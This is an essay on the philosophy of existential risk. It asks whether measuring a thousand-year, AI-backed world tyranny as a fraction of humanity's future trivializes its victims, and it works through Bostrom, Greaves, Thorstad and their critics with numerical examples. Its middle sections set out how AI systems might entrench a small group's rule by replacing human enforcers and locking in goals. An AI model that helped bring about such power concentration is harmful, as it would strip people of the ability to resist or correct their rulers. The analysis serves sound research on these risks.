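# Does Measuring Tyranny as a Share of Humanity's Future Trivialize Its Victims?

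## Long-lasting tyranny, existential catastrophe and humanity's potential

An existential catastrophe destroys humanity's long-term potential. Human extinction is the standard example, and a world dictatorship that never ends is another. Writers on the subject often judge how bad a catastrophe is by how much of humanity's future it destroys. This measure is easy to apply to events that destroy all or nearly all of the future. It is harder to apply to tyranny, because a tyranny can be terrible and last for many lifetimes but still end.

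Suppose a small group gains control of the most powerful AI systems and uses them to rule the world. The systems do the policing, fighting and administration. The regime is oppressive and lasts a thousand years, and billions of people live and die under it. Then it falls and humanity recovers completely, so that every future that was possible before the takeover is possible again.

If humanity survives for many millions of years after a thousand-year tyranny, the regime will have taken up only a tiny part of human history and destroyed only a tiny share of humanity's future. But a person born in the regime's third century would have lived their whole life under it. Does judging the regime by the share of potential it destroyed trivialize such people? Should severity also depend on absolute harm, meaning what an event does to the people who suffer it, regardless of how large humanity's future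 is?

### What the definitions include

The best-known definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Existential Risks* (2002) defines it as a risk whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) kept both halves but reworded the second as "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), a book for general readers, refers more briefly to "risks that threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential".

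In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) surveys the candidate definitions and regards Bostrom's and Ord's as essentially equivalent. She explains that Ord does not need to mention extinction, since an extinct humanity has no potential left. He also leaves the word "permanent" out of his official wording, but his discussion makes clear that he means it. The meaning of "potential" is less settled. Roughly, it is the value of the futures still open to humanity, though Greaves would rather define existential catastrophe in terms of expected value (the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then summed).

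Permanent tyranny counts as an existential catastrophe, like extinction, on all of these definitions because humanity can survive an event and still lose nearly everything it might have achieved. Ord sorts existential catastrophes by the outcome they lock in: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a world "with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form". In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, he called one such future "a world in chains". Greaves argues that if a totalitarian regime took permanent control of the world and most future people lived in very bad conditions, total well-being could fall about as far as it would through extinction. She adds that people who doubt whether early extinction would be so bad are still likely to want a concept that covers such a takeover.

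Bostrom gives a different reason, which matters for the thousand-year case. One of his 2002 categories of existential risk was the "shriek", a future in which humanity reaches a very advanced stage but realises only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. His examples include a repressive world government formed by a small group that controls the first superintelligence and can choose its goals. This is the thousand-year case, except that the regime never ends. Bostrom includes it, however, because of the good it prevents from ever existing. The same paper lists a stable world government that stops technological progress for ever, and points to Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, a novel in which most people are content. By this standard, a regime can be an existential catastrophe without being cruel, and a cruel regime does not count if it ends.

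### Bostrom's table of risks

The 2002 paper also contains a simple scheme that shows where the temporary tyranny goes. Bostrom sorted risks by scope, the size of the group at risk, and by intensity, how badly each member of the group would fare. (Probability is a third dimension, which he left out of the diagram.) An "endurable" risk may cause great destruction, but the group can recover from the damage or find ways to cope. A "terminal" risk kills its targets or cripples them irreversibly, so that they lose most of their chance of living the sort of life they aspire to. These are Bostrom's own examples:

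| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Theft of a car | Fatal car crash |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Bostrom wrote that a "Nazi-style Reich" lasting a decade would be extremely horrible, but he placed it in the global, endurable cell because humanity could eventually recover. He put a worldwide dark age in the same cell, provided that it ended. He set no maximum length, so by the logic of his scheme the thousand-year tyranny belongs in the same category as the thinning of the ozone layer.

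Bostrom anticipated part of the complaint this invites. He said that calling a risk endurable does not mean it is acceptable or not very serious, and he noted that a ten-year Reich could be a terminal risk for many individuals and for persecuted ethnic groups. The personal row of his table also counts a lifetime prison sentence as a terminal outcome for the prisoner. Anyone who spent a whole life under harsh AI-backed rule would be in something like that position. On Bostrom's terms, the regime would therefore be terminal for each of its subjects, over some forty generations, and endurable for humankind. But the people who recover would not be the ones who endured the regime, and the bottom row of the table alone does not show this.

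In 2013 Bostrom drew a finer diagram. It had five levels of scope: personal, local, global, "trans-generational" for harms that reach numerous generations, and "pan-generational" for harms that reach all or almost all future ones. Severity could be imperceptible, endurable or crushing. An intermediate version from 2008, reproduced in Torres's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (2015), had used "transgenerational" for all the generations that could ever exist, so it had no separate row for harms that last for centuries and then stop. The 2013 diagram describes the thousand-year tyranny much better. The tyranny is trans-generational, and if it ruins the lives of its subjects it is also crushing, which puts it only one step in scope below existential catastrophe.

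That step can still be enormous, because the diagram ranks risks without showing how far apart they are. Ord limits his topic in a similar way. He excludes "new dark ages", "terrible though they would be", and a reader could take this as a decision about what to write a book on rather than a ranking. The ranking comes from a further argument about how many people the future might hold.

### The argument from the number of future people

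According to longtermism, improving how the distant future goes is among the most important moral aims, and strong versions of the view put it above all others. Bostrom's basic argument assumes, for simplicity, that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that it makes no difference when a life takes place or whether the person exists yet. He estimates that if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, there is room for at least 10^16 (ten thousand trillion) lives of normal length. Settling space would add vastly more. Even on the Earth-only estimate, cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of one percentage point has the same expected value as saving a hundred million lives. Bostrom also quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which compares peace,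 a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought that going from 99% dead to extinction was a very much worse step than going from peace to 99% dead, because extinction also removes all the later people. Most people think the first step is worse. If Parfit was right, events that permanently close off the future are much worse than disasters humanity can recover from.

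From this Bostrom derived a rule of thumb he named maxipok, which is to make an "OK outcome" as likely as possible. An OK outcome is any future without an existential catastrophe. Read literally, the rule counts the running case, a thousand years of tyranny followed by full recovery, as an OK outcome. Bostrom does not claim that such a world would be fine. He says that the rule has no absolute validity and that there are clearly other moral ends, and he offers it as an aid to setting priorities for people who want to help humankind as a whole. Still, the label shows how little a temporary tyranny can matter when outcomes are judged by humanity's whole future. In the same paper, he calls even a delay of several million years in getting humanity onto a good long-term track "brief".

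### Why AI-backed rule might last

These distinctions matter in practice only if a tyranny could last a thousand years, and so far no totalitarian one has come near it. The economist Bryan Caplan made this point in a post on the economics site Econlib (2005), quoting a draft of his chapter *The totalitarian threat* (2008). Hitler's Thousand-Year Reich lasted less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. In China, Deng Xiaoping let people return to relatively normal lives after Mao died. Caplan then asked whether totalitarianism is inherently short-lived or has been so only by luck. If it is inherently short-lived, he thought, it probably does not count as a global catastrophic risk, but if it has only been luck, totalitarianism is one of the most important such risks to prevent.

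Caplan's own answer concerned succession, because a regime outlives its founder only if the next leaders still believe in it. But a totalitarian state with freer neighbours falls dangerously behind unless it lets its future leaders learn from them, and what those leaders see abroad weakens their faith in the system. He concluded that the technologies to fear are those that help solve the succession problem, and that the political development to fear is movement towards world government, which would leave no neighbours to learn from.

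*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, similarly attributes the end of such regimes to foreign rivals, resistance at home and the death or departure of leaders. Together, these forces have kept any oppressive regime from lasting unchanged for more than a century or so. The Kim dynasty in North Korea, more than 75 years old, is among the longest survivors.

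In *Extreme power concentration*, published by 80,000 Hours in 2025 and since updated, Rose Hadshar considers how AI might affect each of these forces. The most important is resistance at home. A small force can already seize a government, as sixty soldiers did in Dahomey in 1967. But to stay in power, rulers have always needed many other people to guard the prisons, collect the taxes and grow the food, and those people can refuse. Large projects have needed many people too, and the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak. If AI systems did the work and the fighting, Hadshar argues, the population could no longer put pressure on rulers by withholding labour or threatening force. Governments would also lose a selfish reason to look after their people, since AI would supply the revenue that taxpayers supply now.

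Succession could also stop being a problem because a government run by AI systems could go on pursuing a dead ruler's aims indefinitely. The older 80,000 Hours profile adds that digital error correction, which catches and repairs accidental changes in stored data, is one technique that might keep such a system's goals constant. A regime that ruled the whole world would also have no foreign rivals. The lack of rivals is what worried Caplan about world government, though he doesn't mention AI in that passage.

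The likelihood of a long-lasting tyranny is quite uncertain. 80,000 Hours put the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%, using what it called a highly simplified calculation, because a regime would have to arise, dominate much or all of the world, and then entrench itself indefinitely. In a later Econlib post (2008), Caplan thought a world totalitarian order was probably more likely than most people suppose. Hadshar rates the wider danger of extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems, but concedes that AI may turn out less powerful than its developers expect, that competitors may catch up with the leader, and that existing institutions may be strong enough to share out the gains. Would-be rulers might also hold back for fear that their AI systems would turn on them.

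These doubts count more against the possibility of a regime that never falls than against one that falls after a thousand years. Suppose AI weakened the old forces without abolishing them, and the regime had a one in ten chance of collapse in each century. It would then last a thousand years on average. That would require a regime much sturdier than any in the twentieth century, but not a perfect lock-in. The people living under it could not be sure whether it would ever fall. Greaves observes that someone who judged an AI-assisted takeover soon after it happened might think it very probably permanent, but could not be certain.

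## How a thousand-year tyranny comes out as a millionth of the future

Bostrom's 2013 diagram includes an "ephemeral global tyranny" among the risks that are less than existential. A simple calculation shows how far below that threshold such a tyranny falls.

Suppose ten billion people are alive at any time under the thousand-year regime. They live a total of 10^13 (ten trillion) person-years, where a person-year is one person living for one year. That is about a hundred billion lives of a hundred years each. Suppose also that humanity keeps the same population on Earth for a billion years, counting from the takeover. Its future then holds 10^19 person-years, and the 10^13 lived under the regime are one millionth of them.

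Population appears in both the numerator and the denominator of this fraction, so it cancels, leaving a thousand years divided by a billion years. If humanity numbered only ten thousand before, during and after the tyranny, the share would still be one in a million. The number of victims alive each year changes the share only if it differs from the number of people alive in a typical later year.

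### What the sum takes for granted

The calculation gives a year under the regime zero value. Greaves defines the value of humanity's future as what would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly, so a year of zero value is no better or worse than a year with nobody alive. The loss from each year of tyranny is therefore exactly the value of a year of free life. If people under the regime had lives half as good as free ones, the share would fall to half a millionth.

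Like Bostrom's basic argument, the sum also gives every free year the same weight, whenever it comes. This is most of the reason the tyranny's share is so small. Economists often discount instead, giving later benefits less weight, and even a low discount rate would make a billion-year future count as a much shorter one.

Finally, the running case stipulates that the regime leaves nothing behind when it falls. A real tyranny would probably leave some trace, and even a small one could greatly change the sum. If the regime destroyed enough knowledge and culture to make every later year 0.1% worse, the loss would be about a thousandth of the future, a thousand times the loss from the tyranny itself. Making every later year just 0.0001% worse would be enough to double the total.

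### The same victims and a larger future

Bostrom's estimate for a future spent on Earth is lower than the one above. He assumes one billion people alive at a time, which gives 10^16 lives, or 10^18 person-years. If the regime still rules ten billion people, its share rises to one in a hundred thousand. His estimates for a future in space are larger and reduce the share. The table keeps the victims' total at 10^13 person-years and changes only the size of the future.

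| Humanity's future | Person-years | Share taken by the tyranny |
|---|---|---|
| Earth, one billion people at a time | 10^18 | 10^-5 |
| Earth, ten billion people at a time | 10^19 | 10^-6 |
| Settled space, biological humans | 10^34 | 10^-21 |
| Settled space, minds run on computers | 10^54 | 10^-41 |

For the figure of 10^34, Bostrom assumes that settlers could reach galaxies up to about fifteen billion light-years away, and that one star in a thousand has a planet that can support a billion people for a billion years. For 10^54, he assumes that most future minds will be emulations, human brains simulated on computers. A star could power 10^42 computing operations a second, a brain performs about 10^17, and stars last five billion years on average. Bostrom describes both totals as lower bounds. He grants that some of the underlying numbers are debatable, but thinks a few factors of ten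 hardly matter when the totals are this large.

If the future holds 10^34 person-years, a tyranny over ten billion people would have to last 10^18 years to take up a millionth of it. That is a billion times as long as the Earth is likely to stay habitable. The share falls by a factor of 10^35 between the second and last rows of the table, although the regime and its victims are the same in both.

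Doubts about the larger futures raise the tyranny's share less than one would expect. Suppose that someone is 99% sure that humanity will stay on Earth and gives the figure of 10^54 only a 1% chance, the chance Bostrom uses to illustrate the same point. The expected size of the future is still about 10^52 person-years, because the unlikely outcome adds far more to the expected total than the likely one. The tyranny's share of that is 10^-39.

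Another way to average is to work out the share in each possible future first and then average the shares. The Earth branch gives one in a million with a weight of 99%, and the other branch gives practically nothing, so the average is about one in a million. Both calculations are correct, though they differ by a factor of 10^33. The second describes how much of humanity's future the person should expect the tyranny to occupy. The first compares the tyranny with everything at stake, which is closer to how writers on existential risk reason, because they compare expected losses. The first calculation's share can therefore be very small almost entirely because of a future that the person doing the sum thinks will probably never happen.

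### If the danger of extinction continues

All of these totals assume that humanity will live through the years that are physically open to it. The philosopher David Thorstad (2022) drops this assumption in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, using a model from Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. In the model, each century of human life has the same value, v, and the same chance, r, of an existential catastrophe, which is treated as extinction. The chance of surviving the first i centuries is then (1 − r)^i. Multiplying each century's value by the chance of reaching its end, and adding up the results, gives a total of v(1 − r)/r. The future is therefore worth 999 centuries if the risk is 0.1% per century, and four if it is 20%.

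Thorstad uses the model to argue that people who think existential risk is high weaken their own case for the astronomical value of reducing it. The model also gives the share of the future's value lost to the thousand-year tyranny, which wipes out the value of the next ten centuries. If the regime doesn't change the risk of extinction, that share is 1 − (1 − r)^10.

| Risk of extinction per century | Expected future, in centuries | Share lost to a thousand-year tyranny |
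|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 | 1.0% |
| 1% | 99 | 9.6% |
| 9.5% | 9.5 | 63% |
| 20% | 4 | 89% |

The 9.5% row corresponds to the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change. Bostrom notes that the review used an extinction risk of 0.1% per year to work out a discount rate. A constant extinction risk and a constant discount rate have the same effect in the arithmetic, but the reasons for them differ. Someone who worries about extinction can hold that people in the distant future matter as much as people now, but doubt that they will exist.

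The table shows how much the millionth depends on optimism about survival. At a constant risk of 20% per century, humanity has only about an 11% chance of outliving a thousand-year regime, so the tyranny takes up most of humanity's expected future. Bostrom describes estimates of 10% to 20% for this century as fairly typical among people who have studied the question. Anyone who accepts such an estimate and expects the risk to stay that high cannot call a thousand years a trivial part of the future.

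The usual reply is that existential risk is high now but will fall to a low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for five centuries and 0.01% per century after that. Thorstad's formula then makes the future worth about 3,280 centuries, nearly all of it in the safe period. A tyranny lasting the first ten centuries would remove about 0.13% of that value, which is again a small share. Thorstad argues that the hypothesis is probably false. If he is right, the thousand-year tyranny is a small share of the future only if existential risk is already low.

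A later version of the paper, *High risk, low reward*, keeps these results and also examines what happens if centuries become more valuable as the population and living standards rise. An early tyranny then falls in the least valuable centuries, so it takes a smaller share of the future's value. If the hundredth century from now is worth a hundred times as much as the present one, and the risk is 0.1%, a tyranny in the first ten centuries reduces the future's value by about one part in 18,000. If value grows with the square of time, the reduction is about one part in five million.

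These figures assume that growth continues under the regime, so that the eleventh century is as valuable as it would have been anyway. A repressive world government would more plausibly delay growth. If development stops for a thousand years and then resumes where it left off, the expected value of the future is its original value multiplied by the chance that humanity survives the delay. At a risk of 0.1% per century, that chance is about 99%, so the loss is about 1% whatever the pattern of growth. Bostrom can call a delay of millions of years "brief" because he expects the danger to become very small once humanity is technologically mature, and because he thinks a civilisation starting from one planet would take billions of years to reach even 1% of the resources it could eventually use.

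If the risk were zero forever, the future would be infinitely valuable on this model, and any tyranny that ended would destroy exactly zero percent of that value. *High risk, low reward* questions whether infinite value is attainable, because humanity can reach only a finite amount of space.

### If life under the regime is worse than nothing

Valuing a year under the regime at zero may be too generous, because a regime that tortured its subjects or kept them in constant terror could make many of their lives worse than no life at all. If a year under the regime is as bad as k free years are good, each such year loses the value of 1 + k free years, one for the free year it replaced and k for the harm of the year itself. The share then becomes (1 + k) in a million.

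If k is 1, so that a year under the regime is as bad as a free year is good, the share is two in a million. For the regime to destroy half as much value as extinction would, k would have to be about 500,000. Nobody is likely to believe that an average year for a whole population is that bad, even under a very cruel government. With Thorstad's constant risk of 0.1% per century, the required k is only about 49, which someone might defend for a year of severe torture, though hardly for ordinary life under a police state. In Bostrom's scenario of settled galaxies, the required k is around 10^20.

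Counting suffering therefore makes a difference, but the size of the future still determines whether that difference is noticeable. Bostrom mentions that some theories of value recognise states much worse than death, and that the severity axis of his diagram could be extended to include a "hellish" level, but he does not explore the idea. Measuring tyranny as a share of what extinction would destroy raises a deeper problem for people who give suffering much more weight than happiness, because, as Greaves points out, they may not regard early extinction as bad. She accepts that they would need a different benchmark.

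### Example A and Example B

The calculations so far assume a known end date, but nobody living through a takeover would know when it would end. To account for this uncertainty, some philosophers have changed how they define existential catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) argue for such a change in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, using two imaginary regimes.

In Example A, a totalitarian regime takes control of the Earth, uses mass surveillance to prevent rebellion, and leaves no chance of escape. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano throws up so much ash that farming becomes impossible for decades and nobody survives. If "existential catastrophe" meant extinction, the eruption would be the catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think the worst of the damage came earlier, because once the regime was locked in, something was bound to wipe out humanity eventually.

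For the first thousand years, people under the regimes in Example A and the running case could live exactly the same lives. Yet the takeover destroys nearly all of humanity's future in Example A and a millionth of it in the running case. The shares differ entirely because of what happens to other people after these people are dead.

In Example B, a totalitarian regime takes control of the Earth and humanity has only a slight chance of ever escaping. Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe requires the destruction of potential to be permanent, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord think it does not make clear whether the takeover counts. It seems wrong to deny that it does, since people have the same reasons to avoid it as they have to avoid an existential catastrophe. But it would be very odd to call it one if humanity later escaped and recovered. They conclude that a civilisation's potential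 is a matter of degree, and on their definition any event that destroys much of the future's expected value is an existential catastrophe.

Suppose that the chance of escape is 1%, that escape would restore the whole future, and that a future under the regime has no value. The takeover then destroys 99% of the expected value. If the regime later closes off the last route of escape, it destroys the remaining 1%. Cotton-Barratt and Ord count this as a second existential catastrophe because, although the loss is only a ninety-ninth of the size of the first, it also destroys nearly all the expected value that existed immediately before it. If humanity escapes, the expected value jumps back up. They call this an existential "eucatastrophe", borrowing J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale.

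On this definition, a regime that falls after a thousand years may have been an existential catastrophe when it took power. That depends on how likely it was at that moment to last, and hardly at all on how long it actually lasted.

### Greaves's inequality and her three dictators

Greaves works out the same idea in more detail. Let C be the event in question and X the event of humanity going extinct immediately but painlessly. C is an existential catastrophe if

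E(V) − E(V if C) > α × [E(V) − E(V if X)].

E(V) is the expected value of the future before taking C into account, and α is some large fraction. Greaves suggests that 90% would do and that 50% would also be reasonable. An event therefore counts if it destroys more than a fraction α of the expected value that extinction would destroy. (Elsewhere in the paper, discussing alien civilisations, she remarks that her interest is in the absolute loss of value.) A tyranny that is certain to end after a thousand years destroys one millionth of the future's value on the Earth-only calculation, so it misses the lower threshold by a factor of 500,000.

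Greaves's case "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch" resembles Example B. A global dictatorship will very likely last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1% chance that someone will overthrow it. She uses the case against the idea that humanity's potential is the value of the best future still open to it. That future stays open as long as someone might overthrow the dictatorship, so on this definition the dictatorship has destroyed no potential. In terms of expected value, it has destroyed about 99%, which is enough for either value of α.

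One might try to keep the older wording by counting only realistic futures, much as Carlsmith (2021) does in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* when he follows Ord and asks about the paths along which civilisation "could realistically develop". Greaves argues that the line between realistic and merely possible futures has to be a matter of probability, and that it is then simpler to use expected value directly. She also rejects defining potential as the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible course. A permanent dictatorship is frightening because humanity would not be following the best course, and this definition assumes that problem away.

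Secret lock-in raises a different question about whose probabilities go into the formula. In one scenario, a dictatorship takes over the world and life becomes grim for most people. A resistance forms, and people reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. Only the regime's inner core knows that its AI technology has made it permanent. Anyone outside the core who calculates the expected loss from the takeover may get a modest figure, while the dictators would get one close to 100%.

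Suppose the public finds out. If one simply updates on the discovery, the expected value of the future collapses, so the discovery itself seems to be an existential catastrophe. Greaves thinks it more natural to say that the catastrophe happened at the takeover and that people have only now learned of it. She therefore replaces ordinary updating with counterfactual imaging, in which one asks what the discovery would cause, holding fixed everything that came before it. Finding evidence of a lock-in does not cause a lock-in, so the discovery does not change humanity's prospects. She also considers using objective chances, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord have in mind too. The objective chance that such a regime will fall can be close to zero even when nobody outside it has any reason to think so.

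A related puzzle arises for the person born in the regime's third century. By then everyone's probabilities already include the takeover, so if that person applies Greaves's formula to it, the expected value is the same before and after, and the loss is zero. Greaves replies that we should ask whether the takeover was an existential catastrophe at the time, given the evidence people had before it. That seems a good reply, but it means the judgment is always made from outside the regime, at its beginning.

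In the last case, Short-lived astronomical suffering, a powerful sadist in the twenty-first century creates more people than are expected to live from the year 2200 onwards, and their lives are nothing but torture. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 life returns to normal. If there are enough victims, the loss of expected value is as large as the loss from extinction, so the case satisfies the inequality even though it contains no regime in the ordinary sense.

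Greaves nevertheless thinks it might be desirable to leave the case out, so her preferred definition requires a "permanent" loss of a large fraction of expected value. A loss is permanent in this sense if, at every later date, a large fraction of the value that should still lie ahead is missing. After 2200 nothing is missing, so the sadist's crime does not count. Greaves says that the case is unrealistic and that she adds the restriction to focus attention on the dangers people actually face, not because temporary suffering matters less.

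The thousand-year tyranny fails Greaves's definition of an existential catastrophe both because it is too small a part of the future and because it ends. These reasons are separate, since the suffering of the sadist's victims is large enough and still does not count as an existential catastrophe. So, at least on this definition, "not an existential catastrophe" does not mean "less bad than an existential catastrophe".

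### A chance that the regime never ends

The sum can now include uncertainty about how the tyranny will end. Let p be the chance, at the moment of takeover, that the regime is permanent, and suppose that otherwise it lasts a thousand years and leaves no trace. With zero value for life under the regime and a billion years on Earth, the expected share of the future lost is

p + (1 − p) × 10^-6.

If p is 1%, the permanent branch contributes 0.01 and the temporary branch contributes 0.00000099, so the permanent branch contributes about ten thousand times as much. The two are equal only when p is about one in a million.

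Doubling the length of the temporary regime, from one thousand years to two thousand, would add about a millionth of the future to the expected loss. Raising p, the probability that the regime is permanent, from 1% to 1.0001% would add as much. A change in p too small for any forecaster to detect therefore counts as much as another hundred billion lives under tyranny. The share-of-potential measure depends on how likely the regime is to be permanent, and hardly at all on the thousand years of temporary tyranny.

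Making the regime crueller does not change this balance. If a year under it is as bad as k free years are good, the losses in both branches grow by the same factor of 1 + k, and the permanent one is still ten thousand times as large. Cruelty does change the comparison with extinction. If k is positive, a permanent regime destroys more than 100% of the value that extinction would destroy, because that future would be worse for humanity than none.

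The formula also shows why it matters so much whether AI would merely strengthen a regime or make it invulnerable. The regime with a one in ten chance of collapse in each century lasts a thousand years on average, and the expected loss is about a millionth of the future. If there is a 1% chance that this model is wrong and the regime's AI systems have removed every cause of collapse, the expected loss is ten thousand times as large. People living under the regime might notice no difference between the two cases for the first few centuries.

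A takeover with a p of 1% is not an existential catastrophe by Greaves's definition, because it destroys about 1% of the future's expected value rather than 50% or 90%. In expectation, it is as bad as a 1% risk of extinction.

These results depend on a long future. With Thorstad's constant extinction risk of 0.1% per century, the temporary tyranny takes up about 1% of the future, so at a p of 1% the two branches are nearly equal. At a constant risk of 20% per century, the temporary branch is almost ninety times as large as the permanent one.

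## What critics mean by trivializing, and the first replies

Someone can accept every figure in these calculations and still object to the conclusions longtermists draw from them. The objection often starts from three short passages by Bostrom. The surrounding sentences matter a good deal, though only some of them help his case.

### Bostrom's three passages

In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, Bostrom explains why humanity is badly prepared for existential risk. People have learned by trial and error to cope with dangers such as poisonous foods, car accidents, the two world wars, smallpox, the Black Death and AIDS. They have had no such practice with existential risks. He writes that the familiar disasters are tragic for the people immediately affected, but that from the perspective of humankind as a whole even the worst of them are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life".

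He gives his reasons in the next sentence, saying that the disasters did not determine the long-term fate of the species and "haven't significantly affected the total amount of human suffering or happiness". His argument depends only on the first claim. The second is harder to defend because it concerns the misery itself, not whether humanity recovered from it. It could be true only of a very large total, such as all the suffering and happiness in human history, or in history and the future together, and would be absurd as a statement about the people alive in the 1940s.

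Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, distinguishes disasters from which civilisation could recover from those from which it could not. He suggests that the recoverable kind might include an all-out nuclear war between Russia and the United States, or a pandemic that kills 95% of people but misses some groups that quarantined themselves in time. He writes that humanity as a whole might recover from the breakdown of civilisation, which would be "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind", a joke based on Neil Armstrong's words on the Moon. He is more careful in the next sentence, where he calls an existential catastrophe qualitatively distinct from a "mere" collapse of civilisation (his quotation marks), but adds that in our moral and prudential attitudes "perhaps we should simply view both as unimaginably bad outcomes". Torres quoted the joke in a 2021 essay but left out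 that next sentence.

Elsewhere in the same paper, Bostrom uses an absolute measure and a relative one side by side. He cites the Stern Review's estimate that unchecked global warming would reduce welfare by the equivalent of a permanent 5% to 20% cut in consumption per person. "In absolute terms, this would be a huge harm," he writes. But world output grew by about 3,700% over the twentieth century, so he expects other influences on growth to far outweigh the economic damage from warming. He presents this comparison as a way to keep a sense of perspective when taking a "future of humanity" point of view.

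The last passage is Bostrom's 2013 caption to a graph of world population over the previous century. In it he wrote that calamities such as the Spanish flu, the two world wars and the Holocaust "scarcely register", though a reader who looks hard can perhaps just make out a slight, temporary slowing of growth. He was warning readers not to estimate how bad an existential catastrophe would be by imagining something a bit worse than the worst disasters they know. Straight after the graph he says that even this comparison fails to bring out the seriousness of existential risk, because what makes existential catastrophes especially bad is that they would destroy the future, not that they would cause a drop in the graph.

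The population curve was a strange thing to set beside the Holocaust, even though Bostrom does not offer it as a measure of how bad events are. It shows how many people are alive, whatever their lives are like, and deaths disappear from it once births make up the number. A thousand-year tyranny over a steady ten billion people would leave the curve flat.

### What the critics object to

In *Endgame Philosophy*, the opening chapter of *Calamity Theory*, Schuster and Woods (2021) first object to Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which excludes genocide because it destroys one people and not the whole of humanity. They find "obvious callousness" in so strict a threshold, and they think it comes close to excusing the suffering of oppressed peoples, on the grounds that some of humanity survives, to keep the definition consistent. They concede that Bostrom is not denying historic suffering.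 They also object to the caption, arguing that the graph makes a disputable view of what counts as existential look as if the data confirm it.

Schuster and Woods also argue that genocide concerns the whole species, because its perpetrators want to change the human condition permanently by removing some ways of being human from the Earth. They quote the political theorist Hannah Arendt, who held that totalitarian ideologies aim at "the transformation of human nature itself", with the concentration camps as laboratories. They add that existential risk scholars neglect a large body of work on genocide. Bostrom had remarked that a database search found 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on human extinction. When Schuster and Woods searched the same database in March 2020, they found 7,166 papers on genocide. They also cite the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who points out that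 Indigenous peoples have already endured many of the hardships that others fear from climate change, including ecosystem collapse and forced relocation.

Their reading of Bostrom is not always fair. They quote his claim that humanity could recover from a Nazi-style Reich but omit the other half of the sentence, where he calls it extremely horrible. They also group genocide with his "endurable" risks, although his table classes it as terminal for the people it destroys. Part of the disagreement is about the word "existential", which they use for whatever threatens a group's whole way of existing. But the argument about remaking humanity exposes a weakness in the running case, in which, by stipulation, humanity recovers completely once the regime falls. If the regime had wiped out a people, that people's future would be gone for good, so some futures that were possible before the takeover no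 longer would be.

Torres once held views closer to Bostrom's. Schuster and Woods quote Torres's earlier definition of an existential risk as one that would stop humanity from using much of its "cosmic endowment of negentropy" (roughly, the usable energy within its reach) to create astronomical amounts of value. By 2021 Torres had written a short book against longtermism, *Were the Great Tragedies of History "Mere Ripples"?* Torres found the ripples passage callous and thought Bostrom's 2013 paper much worse. There Bostrom supposes that his estimate of 10^54 future years of life has only a 1% chance of being right, and still concludes that lowering existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would do as much good as saving a billion people a hundred billion times over. (On his own figures, the multiple should be about 10^21 rather than a hundred billion.) Torres took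 this to mean that someone who had to choose between saving a billion people from electrocution and making a nearly negligible cut in existential risk ought to let the billion die.

Bostrom is more guarded than that. He works within a simplified theory of value without trying to settle whether it is correct, and he introduces the practical conclusion with "One might consequently argue". In *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021), an essay for the magazine Current Affairs, Torres looked at how such ideas affect wealthy people's view of climate change. The super-rich have done more than their share to cause it and will suffer least from it, since they can buy islands and bunkers. But Torres thought longtermism was a deeper reason for comments about climate by Jaan Tallinn, a technology investor who co-founded a Cambridge centre on existential risk.

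The philosopher Peter Singer, who has long argued for doing more to end world poverty, made a milder form of the charge. In *The Hinge of History*, Singer (2021) responds to a blog post by Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, who saw a good chance that humanity would begin to settle the galaxy this century. The post reminds Singer of Parfit's remark that people now live at the "hinge of history", a dangerous few centuries that humanity must survive before it can spread beyond the Earth. Singer grants that this could be true. Crediting Torres, he warns that looking at current problems through the lens of existential risk can shrink them "to almost nothing" and provide a rationale for almost anything that improves humanity's odds of survival. In the full essay, which Common Dreams (2021) reprinted, he gives two precedents. Marx's vision of communism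 as the goal of history gave Lenin and Stalin a justification for their crimes, and the Nazis thought a "Thousand-Year Reich" justified exterminating or enslaving people they considered inferior.

Singer does not suggest that anyone now writing about the hinge of history would condone atrocities, but he observes that Marx never imagined a regime terrorising its people in his name. He advises reducing the risk of extinction in ways that also benefit people alive now and in the near future. He thinks that helping people escape poverty and get an education is as likely as almost anything else to do good if this is the hinge of history, and will have been worth doing if it is not.

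Singer's precedents clearly apply to AI-backed rule, though he does not make the connection. A small group that seized power with AI systems could claim to be steering humanity through its most dangerous centuries, and use the share-of-potential measure to argue that a temporary tyranny was a small sacrifice.

Cremer and Kemp (2024) both worked at institutes devoted to existential risk when they circulated the 2021 version of their critique of the field, *Democratising Risk*. They argue that an outlook they call techno-utopian has dominated the field. It combines total utilitarianism (the view that one should maximise total well-being), strong longtermism and transhumanism (which sees value in exploring posthuman forms of life). They examine three definitions of existential risk (Bostrom's, Ord's and the one based on expected value) and find them all "fixated on future value". On these definitions,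 they write, "the tragedy to be averted is not the suffering or loss of existing humans".

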